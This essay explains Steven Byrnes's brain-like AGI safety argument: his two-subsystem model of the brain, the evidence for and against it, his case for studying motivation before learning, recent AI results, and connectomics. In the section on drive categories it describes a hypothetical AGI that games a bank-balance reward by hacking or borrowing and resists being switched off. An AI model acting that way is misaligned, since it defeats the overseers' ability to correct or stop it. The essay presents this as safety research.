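# Steven Byrnes's case for differential progress in brain-like AGI research

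## The 2022 series and its picture of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks neuroscientists are working on their problems in a dangerous order. He argues that if researchers discover how the brain learns, people will be able to build human-level artificial intelligence. If researchers still don't know by then how the brain generates its motivations, he thinks nobody will know how to make such a machine care about human beings. He therefore wants the work on motivation to come first. This is a case for differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means that people should speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones, because the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do.

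Byrnes is a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He laid the groundwork for the argument in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen blog posts that are together as long as a 300-page book. The posts came out from January 2022 until May, when he announced the last one in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022). He revised the series in 2024 and again in January 2026, and described the 2026 changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026).

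Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can figure things out and carry out large projects without human help, as people and societies do. One of his examples is founding a company and building it up over years to a billion dollars of annual revenue. Brain-like AGI, in his sense, would do such things using the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence, whether researchers copied them from the brain or discovered them independently. No one has built such a system yet, and it would not be a simulation of anybody's brain.

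Byrnes does not want anyone to build brain-like AGI, which he expects will probably kill everyone. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, who need not like earthquakes. He thinks there is a well over 50% chance that future AGI will resemble the brain closely enough for his series to matter. His timeline is deliberately loose, at five to 25 years, possibly more or less.

The algorithm he has in mind is a type of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result from a rule called the reward function, and adjusts itself to score better in future. "Model-based" means that the program also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can reject a bad plan without trying it. The actor proposes actions, and the critic learns to estimate how much reward each one will bring. For example,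 when a child touches a hot stove, the pain acts as a very low score. After that, the child expects pain at the thought of touching the stove and thinks of something else to do.

Byrnes places the actor and the model roughly in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain; the critic in the striatum, a large structure beneath it; and the reward function in the hypothalamus and brainstem, small and evolutionarily old regions at the base. He admits that this only loosely fits the textbook account, in which rewards depend on the state of the world and the action taken. In the brain, he thinks, they also depend on what the animal is thinking. A brain-like AI would have a reward function too, but a programmer could make it reward anything, not just the things that hunger, pain and the social instincts lead people to want. The AI could therefore think much as people do without sharing any of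 their desires.

### Two subsystems

The series builds on a claim about which parts of the brain learn from scratch, which Byrnes makes in the second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. He says a system learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the organism no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within that organism's lifetime. A neural network whose weights start as random numbers fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive.

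A brain region can learn from scratch even if its learning rules, its large-scale wiring to other regions and the speed at which it learns are all innate. The cortex would still fit the definition if it had fifty thousand patches that each used a different learning algorithm. Some lasting changes in the brain don't count as learning from scratch. For example, a circuit in the hypothalamus of mice makes them more aggressive after they win several fights. Byrnes treats this as a counter, a single adjustable quantity in an otherwise fixed program, like the one a video game uses to track a player's health.

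Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that he thinks learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. They are the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about another 10%. His broad definitions of cortex and striatum include the hippocampus and much of the amygdala. He originally put the Learning Subsystem at 96% of the brain's volume, but in July 2024 he lowered the figure to "more than 90%" after deciding that the thalamus and pallidum did not clearly belong. He calls the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It contains circuits that the genome specifies, works from birth, and sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals.

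Because of this division, genes cannot wire an innate reaction directly to neurons that learn what they represent, and most of Byrnes's later work depends on this point. For example, a mouse benefits from running away from birds of prey. An approaching bird looks like a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field, so the obvious design is a blob detector wired directly to the circuits for running away. The detector cannot be in the visual cortex, because neurons there come to represent particular patterns only as the animal sees the world. Some group of them may learn to respond to expanding dark blobs, or none may, and the group will differ from mouse to mouse. Genes that guide the growth of a nerve fibre therefore have no fixed place to send it. The detector has to be somewhere with a layout settled in advance, and mice do have a bird-detecting circuit in the brainstem, wired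 directly to a brainstem circuit for running away.

On this theory, the brain therefore needs two sets of sensory processing areas. Visual input goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, and taste input goes to both a region of cortex and a nucleus in the medulla. Byrnes thinks a competent engineer would also have included both sets, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden, in *The Accidental Mind*, cites the duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy engineering.

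The address problem is much worse for abstractions. People care about debt, popularity and their professional standing, and no gene can specify which neurons will represent these. Byrnes's answer is a layer of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, explains them clearly in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Each assessor learns to predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for crying or for goosebumps, from whatever is active in the cortex. A thought about shivering kittens then reaches the innate circuitry as a prediction of crying, in a format that the genome can specify. There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. Byrnes later wrote at length about whether this arrangement can produce compassion or guilt.

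This picture also explains how similar learning machinery can produce very different behavior in different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and a human's might reward gaining status among other people. Byrnes offers this as a simplification, but the principle is familiar from computing, where the same learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on its rewards and data.

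Byrnes also holds that every human motive, including the noble ones, comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. The 2026 revision gives three arguments for this. If programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, permanently to zero, its outputs will stay random and it will never start to pursue justice. Researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells behind parenting and sociability in rodents, just as they have for aggression. And a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would contain only facts about what is, and Byrnes agrees with David Hume that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from such facts. Only the rodent findings are experimental support. The MuZero comparison shows what happens to one kind of algorithm without a reward, so it can persuade only readers who already accept that the brain runs something of that kind.

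### The evidence

Byrnes is confident in this picture mostly because he has found it useful. For years he has assumed that the cortex learns from scratch, tried to explain one fact after another under that constraint, and found satisfying explanations where a false assumption should have led to dead ends. This is a reasonable way to form a belief, but his confidence is hard to pass on to others because he both devised the explanations and judged them. There are also several kinds of evidence that others can check more easily, and they vary in strength.

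Newborns offer the most direct test. If the cortex is useless at first, whatever useful things a newborn does must come from elsewhere. In a 2023 paper that Byrnes cites, Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Byrnes is still wary of research on newborns. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or just stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights. And a three-month-old baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

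The cortex also uses broadly similar tissue for vision, language and planning. Where the tissue does vary, between regions with three layers and regions with six, it changes gradually. One learning algorithm with adjustable settings would explain this. It is much harder to see how such uniform tissue could have different skills already built in.

Byrnes also bases part of his case on granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations, from which later neurons can pick out the useful ones. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of the brain's neurons, while the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Byrnes infers that the fine connections are random, in which case anything downstream would have to learn how to use the mixture. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in how their equivalent cells are connected. The argument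 is good for the cerebellum and for flies but weaker for the cortex, where the randomness is more of a conjecture.

Comparisons between species support the same view. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Flexible, intelligent behaviour seems to go with a large telencephalon. But this does not prove that the telencephalon starts out empty, since a bigger store of innate skills would also take up space.

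Fruit flies, whose line split from ours some 700 million years ago, have a similar division of labour. Smell signals travel both to the mushroom body, a centre for learned associations, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. Marblestone adds that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body. That is roughly what one would expect if many separate signals trained many separate assessors.

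The newest evidence comes from counts of cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, start from atlases of the whole mouse brain, published in 2023, which sort neurons into types by their active genes. In these atlases, the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many distinct types, while the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum largely repeat the same ones. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex, which supports higher thought, to have the greatest variety; one estimate from 2004 put the number of types there as high as 1,000.

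Chen and Macosko describe the relation between a region's number of cell types, K, and its number of neurons, N, as a power law, K ∝ Nᵃ. In the learning regions the exponent a is below one, so a region with twice the neurons has fewer than twice the types. In the steering regions it is above one, so types multiply faster than neurons. They explain the difference by function. A learning system gains capacity from more copies of the same unit, much as an artificial network gains capacity from more weights. A set of instincts is more like tax software, in which each special case needs its own code. For swallowing alone, the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in sequence while tracking breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach.

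The counts are solid and go against what the field had assumed, but they don't establish which algorithms the brain uses. A cell's active genes reveal little about the strength of its connections, which is presumably where a cortex with inborn knowledge would store it. A few types of neuron, precisely wired, could hold a good deal of innate structure. The atlases do make it less likely that the cortex holds many instincts each built from its own special cells, as the hypothalamus appears to.

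The preprint is also not an independent check on the theory. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, and they thank Marblestone for conversations. Marblestone commented on drafts of Byrnes's series, and the 2023 study of cell types that he cites in support of the series is one of the atlases behind the preprint. Only some of the data, and none of the interpretation, come from outside this circle of acquaintances.

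### The other side

Several schools of thought reject the idea that the cortex starts out empty. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that natural selection gave the mind specialised modules for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing mates and catching cheats. Their main argument is that experience is compatible with far too many conclusions, and an animal with only a general-purpose learner would die before it found the right ones. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a kind of probabilistic program hold a related view. Because children need very few examples to grasp a new concept, these researchers conclude that children begin with structured knowledge of objects and other people.

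A different group speaks of "evolutionary pretraining". They accept that the cortex resembles a neural network, but think that evolution has already trained it and that experience only refines it. Tony Zador's 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning* takes a similar view. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome must carry compressed rules for generating the brain's connections because it is far too small to list them. He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. Byrnes starts from the same mismatch in size and concludes that the fine wiring of granule cells is random. The mismatch alone doesn't establish whether the wiring is random, since a short rule can produce orderly wiring as easily as disorderly wiring.

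Byrnes replies that the worry about too many possibilities confuses learning from scratch with lacking strong innate biases. A convolutional image-recognition network starts with random weights, but it learns much faster because it has a built-in preference for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Byrnes also objects that Zador's paper treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn. With a disclaimer about his expertise, he mentions a 2010 study of the roundworm *C. elegans* as a point against evolutionary pretraining. The study found one smell pathway for learning and another for innate responses, whereas the pretraining view would lead one to expect a single pathway that experience adjusts.

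The most detailed challenge came from a reader in the comments under the second post. The reader pointed out that animals that had never seen anything, because experimenters had sewn their eyelids shut, still had neurons in the visual cortex tuned to edges at particular angles. Orderly maps of such neurons appear in species that diverged as much as 64 million years ago. Byrnes asked whether the tuning would survive without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex. So the edge detectors may be learned after all, from data that the body generates itself.

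That saves the hypothesis but makes it less clear. If genes can shape what the brain learns from as well as its learning rule, much of what people ordinarily call innate will count as learned from scratch. The reader made a similar point with an extreme case, arguing that a learning rule whose first step was to set every connection to its adult value would satisfy the definition but make it meaningless.

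Byrnes's larger argument does not depend on how edge detectors arise. He could concede that they are innate and still hold that the genome cannot refer directly to concepts like "debt" or "colleague". An innate module for social exchange in the cortex, which Cosmides and Tooby's view suggests, would seriously weaken the argument, because evolution could then have attached feelings to it directly, and the hypothalamus would be the wrong place to look for the roots of morality. On that narrower question, the counts of cell types somewhat favor Byrnes, and cleaner experiments on newborns might settle it.

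Marblestone, the theory's most prominent advocate in neuroscience, calls it ["far from validated in its details"](#) and thinks testing it properly would require large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

Byrnes accepts that if the tests contradict his neuroscience claims, readers should discard the rest of the series too. When he revised the series in January 2026, he still listed a careful check of those claims among the open problems, and he knew of nobody who had done one.

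## Why he wants motivation understood before learning

If one part of the brain learns and another part supplies its rewards, researchers could work out either part first. Byrnes wants them to start with the rewards. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To build an AGI, people need the brain's learning algorithm, or something like it, and only a few of the brain's innate drives.
2. The social instincts behind compassion, guilt and fairness are not among those few.
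3. Developers will write reward functions of their own instead, and nobody knows how to write one that keeps a very capable AGI under control.
4. So if researchers find the learning algorithm first, people will be able to build AGI before they know how to make it care about anyone.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that a designer could give an AGI into three categories. Category A contains the drives it needs to become intelligent at all. He puts curiosity there, partly because reinforcement-learning programs needed something like it to win the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An AGI might need innate curiosity only at first, before it has learned that new information is useful. Once it knows a lot, it will look for new information because it has learned that this helps with, say, inventing a better solar cell.

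Curiosity alone could also lead an AGI to study something useless, such as ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore suspects that Category A includes a drive to pay attention to people and their language, as newborns seem to do with faces. He doesn't think any of this would be very hard to build. Software can already tell speech from other sounds, and he thinks a competent researcher might find a working set of drives after a couple of tries, though he allows that it could be extremely difficult.

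Category B is everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including hunger, awe, fear of spiders and the social instincts. Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require social instincts is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood science, language and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. If an AI could do as much, he says, everyone would call it an AGI. Sociopaths can also give correct answers about what is honourable or just, but the answers don't motivate them. He also cites people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and few negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, though their social drives differ widely.

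Sociopaths are good evidence that an intelligent being can lack compassion and guilt, which is all the argument requires. They don't show that an AGI could do without social drives altogether. Byrnes says that sociopaths have some, since they find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys. They also grew up among people who talked to them and taught them, and they presumably had the drive to attend to people that he tentatively puts in Category A. Nobody has seen a mind learn science without any social drives.

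Category C covers drives that no animal has. Byrnes would bet that any machine-learning researcher building an AI to increase a bank balance would put the bank balance in the reward function. This would work until the AI became capable enough to find methods its makers never intended, such as borrowing money or hacking the bank's website. It would also have a reason to escape human control, because people who noticed what it was doing would try to stop it. Developers today can switch off a misbehaving program, change the reward and try again, but they can't do this with a program that is able to stop them.

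A more careful developer might prefer a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but Byrnes says that no one knows how to write this as code. He thinks there may well be excellent drives in Category C that nobody has found. He looks to human instincts for ideas because some people turn out wise and kind, so at least one set of innate drives can produce those traits.

### The two races

In 2023 Byrnes described the problem as two races. In the first, he wants researchers to understand the Steering Subsystem, especially the social instincts, before they understand the cortex's learning algorithms, and ideally long before. In the second, which is against time, he wants them to discover those learning algorithms as late as possible, because each year of delay gives safety research another year. He also considered how geopolitics, computer security and chip prices might change in the meantime,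 but none of these gave him a strong reason to favor or oppose delay.

Suppose, using invented dates, that researchers will understand learning in 2040 and steering in 2050. For the ten years in between, people could build AGI without knowing how to make it care. The table shows what happens if a new technique brings one or both discoveries forward by three years.

| Invented scenario | Learning understood | Steering understood | Gap | Time for safety work, from 2026 |
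|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years | 14 years |
| Steering three years sooner | 2040 | 2047 | 7 years | 14 years |
| Learning three years sooner | 2037 | 2050 | 13 years | 11 years |
| Both three years sooner | 2037 | 2047 | 10 years | 11 years |

Speeding up all of neuroscience equally leaves the gap unchanged and takes three years away from safety research. In general, if an advance brings learning forward by *l* years and steering by *s* years, the gap changes by *l* − *s*, and safety researchers lose *l* years. So an advance is clearly good only if it speeds up steering a lot and learning hardly at all.

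The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Byrnes expects it to take only a couple of years to turn a complete learning algorithm into a working AGI. With these dates, the AGI would arrive in about 2042, so understanding steering in 2047 would be almost as useless as understanding it in 2050. A smaller gap helps only if partial knowledge is useful or developers are willing to wait. The better reason to want steering understood sooner is that nobody knows the real dates, and if the two discoveries might come close together, three years could decide which comes first.

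### What neuroscientists study

Byrnes complains that neuroscience is working in the opposite order. He estimates that almost all the best algorithm-minded researchers study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study the hypothalamus and brainstem only at the few spots that connect directly to the learning algorithms, such as the cells that release dopamine. His impression is that they have written many thousands of papers on how a reward changes the brain, and almost none on how the brain computes the reward.

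Researchers could understand learning before motivation because they can study learning without knowing how motivation works. An experimenter needs only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. She doesn't need to know why the rat's brain treats cheese as good. Researchers have mapped some hypothalamic circuits in detail, but often for medical reasons. For example, they know a lot about the circuits for hunger because of research on obesity.

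Byrnes hasn't counted the papers, and "practically none" sounds odd when he cites studies of aggression and parenting in rodents. His claim makes more sense as a complaint about theory. Neuroscientists collect facts about the hypothalamus, but he thinks they rarely use them to explain how a brain calculates rewards for a learning algorithm.

He also thinks the cortex, with its uniform tissue, is easier to understand than the many specialised circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, researchers working on learning have both the simpler problem and most of the talent, and the Steering Subsystem is unlikely to be understood first without a large shift of effort towards it. His hopes depend on the social instincts being a small enough part of the Steering Subsystem for researchers to understand them without understanding the rest.

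### Disagreement among those who share his picture

Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur turned neuroscientist, helped lead Byrnes to the two-part picture of the brain, but in his book *A Thousand Brains* he concludes that AGI will not be a catastrophic risk. In Byrnes's paraphrase, which he admits may be a bit mean, Hawkins argues that the cortex has no goals of its own and that dangerous urges come from the older parts of the brain, so a machine modelled on the cortex will be safe. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Developers will have to add a source of motivation to make it do anything, and its safety will depend on which one they add.

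He also thinks that Hawkins contradicts himself. Hawkins hopes that people will follow the cortex and its wish to understand the universe, and overcome the crude urges of the older brain. But if the cortex has no goals, as Hawkins claims, it can't wish to understand anything. Byrnes has the stronger argument here, at least if he paraphrases Hawkins fairly.

Dileep George, who founded the company Numenta with Hawkins and holds a similar view of the brain, has also argued against worrying this early. Byrnes replied in 2024 that safety needs planning ahead. Byrnes expects only a couple of years of debugging, speeding up the code and training once someone has the full algorithm. Researchers who waited until then would have to solve the whole safety problem in that time. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), a pair of posts on why he is more pessimistic than many of his colleagues, he predicts that AI will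 improve very quickly at that stage and that a single superintelligence will become dominant.

He expects things to move fast because he thinks a brain-like AGI will need little computing power. In his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he estimates that the brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip, and that the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would be more than enough for a better algorithm. If he is wrong about this, developers will spend years building up to AGI, and George's wish to deal with problems as they appear becomes more reasonable.

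Other researchers are more hopeful about neuroscience as a whole. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues point out that humans, the only general intelligences we know of, explore safely and cooperate. They suggest many ways to borrow from the brain, including training AI on brain recordings and scaling up designs based on human cognition. Scaling up such designs is close to the work Byrnes wants people to delay. He agrees that neuroscience can help with safety, but he would judge each project by whether it explains the brain's learning or its motivation.

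### Restraint and secrecy

Byrnes largely concedes the objection that if one neuroscientist doesn't study the cortex, others will. In the 2023 post he asks AI researchers to keep ideas that could lead to AGI out of papers and public code, and asks their managers not to base pay, hiring or promotion on publications. He mentions SpaceX as a company that publishes far less than AI companies do. He doubts that any of this will gain much time, but he thinks it is worth doing and has no better ideas.

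The objection is weaker against the other half of his advice, to study how the brain computes social rewards. So few people work on this that one more could make a real difference, whatever others do.

Byrnes follows his own rule and mostly avoids sharing his theories about what powerful AI needs and what language models lack. He reasons that publishing them might bring AGI closer if they are right, and that little is lost by withholding them if they are wrong. He makes an exception for ideas that help safety more than they speed up AGI.

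The same concern affects how he ranks research projects. He gives checking his own neuroscience claims three stars out of five. He takes off half a star because he is already confident in the claims, unjustifiably so by his own account. He takes off another one and a half because parts of the work come uncomfortably close to unravelling the brain's learning algorithms, which he rates at minus five stars. His whole argument therefore depends on claims that need testing, but he would rather people did not run some of the tests.

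The Astera Institute, Byrnes's employer, has paid for his research since August 2022, and he names it among the places that do neuroscience in order to build AGI. This suggests that he hasn't yet persuaded his own employer, though it isn't evidence against his argument.

### Language models

The biggest objection is that the first AGI may not be brain-like. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, learn to predict text, and their developers then train them with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If such models become AGI before brain-like systems do, it will matter much less which part of the brain neuroscientists understand first.

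In a 2023 post, Byrnes called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who thinks that language models will stop improving before they can transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". Chess engines keep improving too, he wrote, and no one expects them to take over the world. He now thinks language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at other, essential things. He extends this view to models with far more reinforcement learning than today's. He would bet against such models taking over the world, but he isn't sure.

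Byrnes loosely estimates that a brain-like AGI that could, for example, build up a company unaided is five to 25 years away. He doubts that language models will get there first. Readers can't fully check his reasons, because he has discussed some of them in scattered posts and comments but has never published the full case and doesn't plan to.

Results from 2026 have made his view harder to defend. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But in each project a client has already decided what is wanted, whereas a company's founder has to decide that herself and keep revising the decision for years.

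In the same month, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. A computer can check every step of a proof but can do this for few business decisions. Still, no human had proved the hypothesis since it was proposed in 1859. Byrnes said in June 2026 that language models would always be worse than people at the kind of research that produces a new type of AI. That research takes a different skill from proving theorems, but the proof makes a permanent limit less plausible.

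Another test comes closer to what he means by figuring things out. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to explore, guess the goal and plan. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. After the model's release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. As AGI Society points out, neither said what definition he was using. By Byrnes's definition they are wrong so far, because working out a small artificial world is much easier than running a business in the real one.

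METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced the result that bears most directly on his timeline. In November 2026, after seeing internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In June Byrnes had compared the help language models would give in inventing a new type of AI to the help researchers get from GitHub, a website for sharing code. Doubling the pace is much more than one would expect from a tool like that. But METR measured progress with existing methods, and Byrnes's prediction is about discovering new ones.

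None of these results shows an AI carrying out a multi-year project on its own, so none refutes him. But his standard is very hard to test in advance. By the time an AI has built a company from nothing, it will be too late to use the result to decide what neuroscientists should study.

Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than Byrnes does. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *what the hell happened with agi timelines* that, after a year of scepticism, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent "intelligence explosion" in early 2026. In November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, said in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

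On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes (2026) wrote in *My AGI safety research* that his main worry was the same as in 2019. He still thinks that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs".

He also isn't reassured by how helpful today's language models are. In the second *Foom & Doom* post, he argues that they behave well largely because they learned to imitate people. A brain-like AGI would get its desires mainly from its rewards, so he thinks success with language models is weak evidence about whether it would be safe.

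His case for the work holds even if he is wrong about language models. No one knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so he thinks safety researchers should prepare for several. He cites an estimate that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety, and guesses that well under 1% of it goes to technical research on anything other than language models. That would be less than $1.5 million. Even someone who thinks brain-like AGI has only a one-in-ten chance of coming first could reasonably call this too little.

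### Finding the algorithm without neuroscience

Byrnes accepts that AI researchers might also discover the brain's learning algorithm, or an equivalent, without help from neuroscientists. He says someone will either copy it from the brain or reinvent something similar. Experiments on learning algorithms need only computers, and AI systems now speed them up. Studying the hypothalamus usually means experimenting on animals, which AI can't speed up nearly as much.

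If AI researchers in the invented example reinvent the learning algorithm in 2032, the gap grows from 10 years to 18, and only six years remain for safety work. Neuroscientists who gave up studying the cortex would have done so for nothing. The possibility of such a reinvention seriously weakens the case for holding back research on learning, and it grows more likely as AI takes over more of the research.

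AI developers have no particular reason to stumble on the circuits behind compassion, because they can make useful products with much simpler rewards. If they find the brain's learning algorithm early, there will be less time to find a good reward function. Byrnes said in June 2026 that for the technical problem of making AGI safe, it doesn't much matter whether humans or language models invent the next kind of AI. He also thinks the choice of reward function would matter in any AGI that learns mainly by reinforcement, even if its designers took nothing from the brain.

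## The 2023 case for connectomics

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, and connectomics is the technology of making such maps. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argued that better maps would greatly help researchers understand the brain's motivations but barely help them understand how it learns. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, here the risk that AI wipes out humanity.) Such an advance is clearly good in terms of his two races. He also hoped that good maps would make it more realistic to run a human brain as software.

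### How researchers make the maps

A US government programme called MICrONS mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. At Baylor College of Medicine, the mouse watched film clips while a microscope recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it might lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then photographed the slices over about six months.

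At Princeton, software aligned the images, traced each cell from slice to slice and found 524 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. When people checked samples by hand, they estimated that 96% of the synapses the software marked were real and that it had found 89% of those present.

The software still makes mistakes, especially with axons, the long thin fibres that carry a neuron's output. It breaks them into fragments or joins pieces of different cells, and people have to correct the result. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take two weeks. By September 2024, people and error-correcting programs had made more than a million edits, but only 1,433 of about 84,000 neurons had proofread axons, and some of those were incomplete.

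The finished map shows the shapes of the cells and the synapses between them, but leaves out much of the chemistry. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, note that neurons use many different transmitters and receptors, and that chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its structure. Byrnes adds the activity of glia (brain cells that aren't neurons), information that cells might store in gene expression, chemicals that spread outside synapses, and neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules that neurons use as signals.

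### Wiring in the cortex

Byrnes compares a map of the cortex to the weights of a trained artificial neural network. The map would mostly record what one animal had learned, and would reveal only indirectly how the animal had learned it. Someone who had every weight of a language model but had never heard of the training method would have trouble working it out. He also thinks little is left to gain, because neuroscientists have probably already written hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex.

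MICrONS is a good test of this claim because its sponsor, the US intelligence research agency IARPA, hoped for the opposite. IARPA's original description of the programme, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, proposed to "revolutionize machine learning" by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms, explicitly including its learning rules. Scientific American put the cost at $100 million in *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

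Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, explained the idea to Joshua New in *5 Q's for Dr. Jacob Vogelstein, Program Manager at IARPA*. Some neuroscientists think the cortex repeats one standard circuit of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, which would fit in about a cubic millimetre. If researchers could determine how that circuit works, programmers might be able to build machines that learn from a few examples, as people do.

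The results for AI were useful but fell far short of a revolution in machine learning. IARPA's later summary, *MICrONS*, reports that an algorithm informed by neuroscience was shown in 2019 to be able to outperform the state of the art, and that the final algorithms coped better with noisy images. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network that predicts how this mouse's neurons respond to videos. But researchers trained it on the recordings of the neurons' activity, not on their wiring, and it imitates a cortex that has already done its learning.

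The main finding about the wiring also favours Byrnes. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of neurons that had a synapse with pairs whose fibres came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other without forming one. Neurons that responded to similar things in the videos were more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. The researchers found the same pattern in an ordinary artificial network that they trained to classify images by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. In older models, the pattern comes from a different rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Since both rules produce the pattern, finding it in a mouse doesn't reveal which rule the mouse uses.

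The wiring does contain some clues about learning. Among neurons with fibres close enough to connect, those that responded to similar images were more likely to share a synapse, but those that responded to the same part of the visual field generally weren't. Ding and colleagues think this may help explain what makes individual synapses form or strengthen. A learning rule is also hard to infer from a single adult mouse. Jain and Lichtman suggest comparing connectomes from different stages of development and different kinds of learning, which could reveal how experience changes the wiring. Cheap connectomics would make such comparisons routine. Byrnes's claim that maps reveal little about learning is therefore more likely to hold for the maps researchers have now than for the hundreds they might make later.

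Some investors think that studying the brain will lead to better AI. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that Thomas Reardon, who led the work on Meta's Neural Band, was raising money for a company called Flourish. By June it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than language models, and one of its neuroscientists has talked of collecting brain data at several scales to find the brain's core algorithm. A well-funded company will therefore be looking for that algorithm in whatever wiring maps become public, though this doesn't show that the maps will reveal it.

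### Wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem

The other half of the argument concerns circuits that the genome specifies. If a circuit in the hypothalamus is innate, its wiring is much closer to the program Byrnes wants to read. In his review of 2024, he wrote that the hypothalamus and brainstem have hundreds of tiny cell groups, each with its own peculiar role, and that researchers had not measured most of them. He worried that his work on social instincts would stall on a question that no experiment had addressed, and hoped that connectomics would soon mass-produce such measurements.

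His enthusiasm comes partly from having read hundreds of papers in which researchers inject a tracer into a brain region to see where its neurons send their fibres. He says he would gladly trade 20 brain-scan papers for one of these. The cell counts by Chen and Macosko are another reason to want data in bulk. If the steering regions contain so many distinct cell types, understanding one circuit there won't reveal much about the next.

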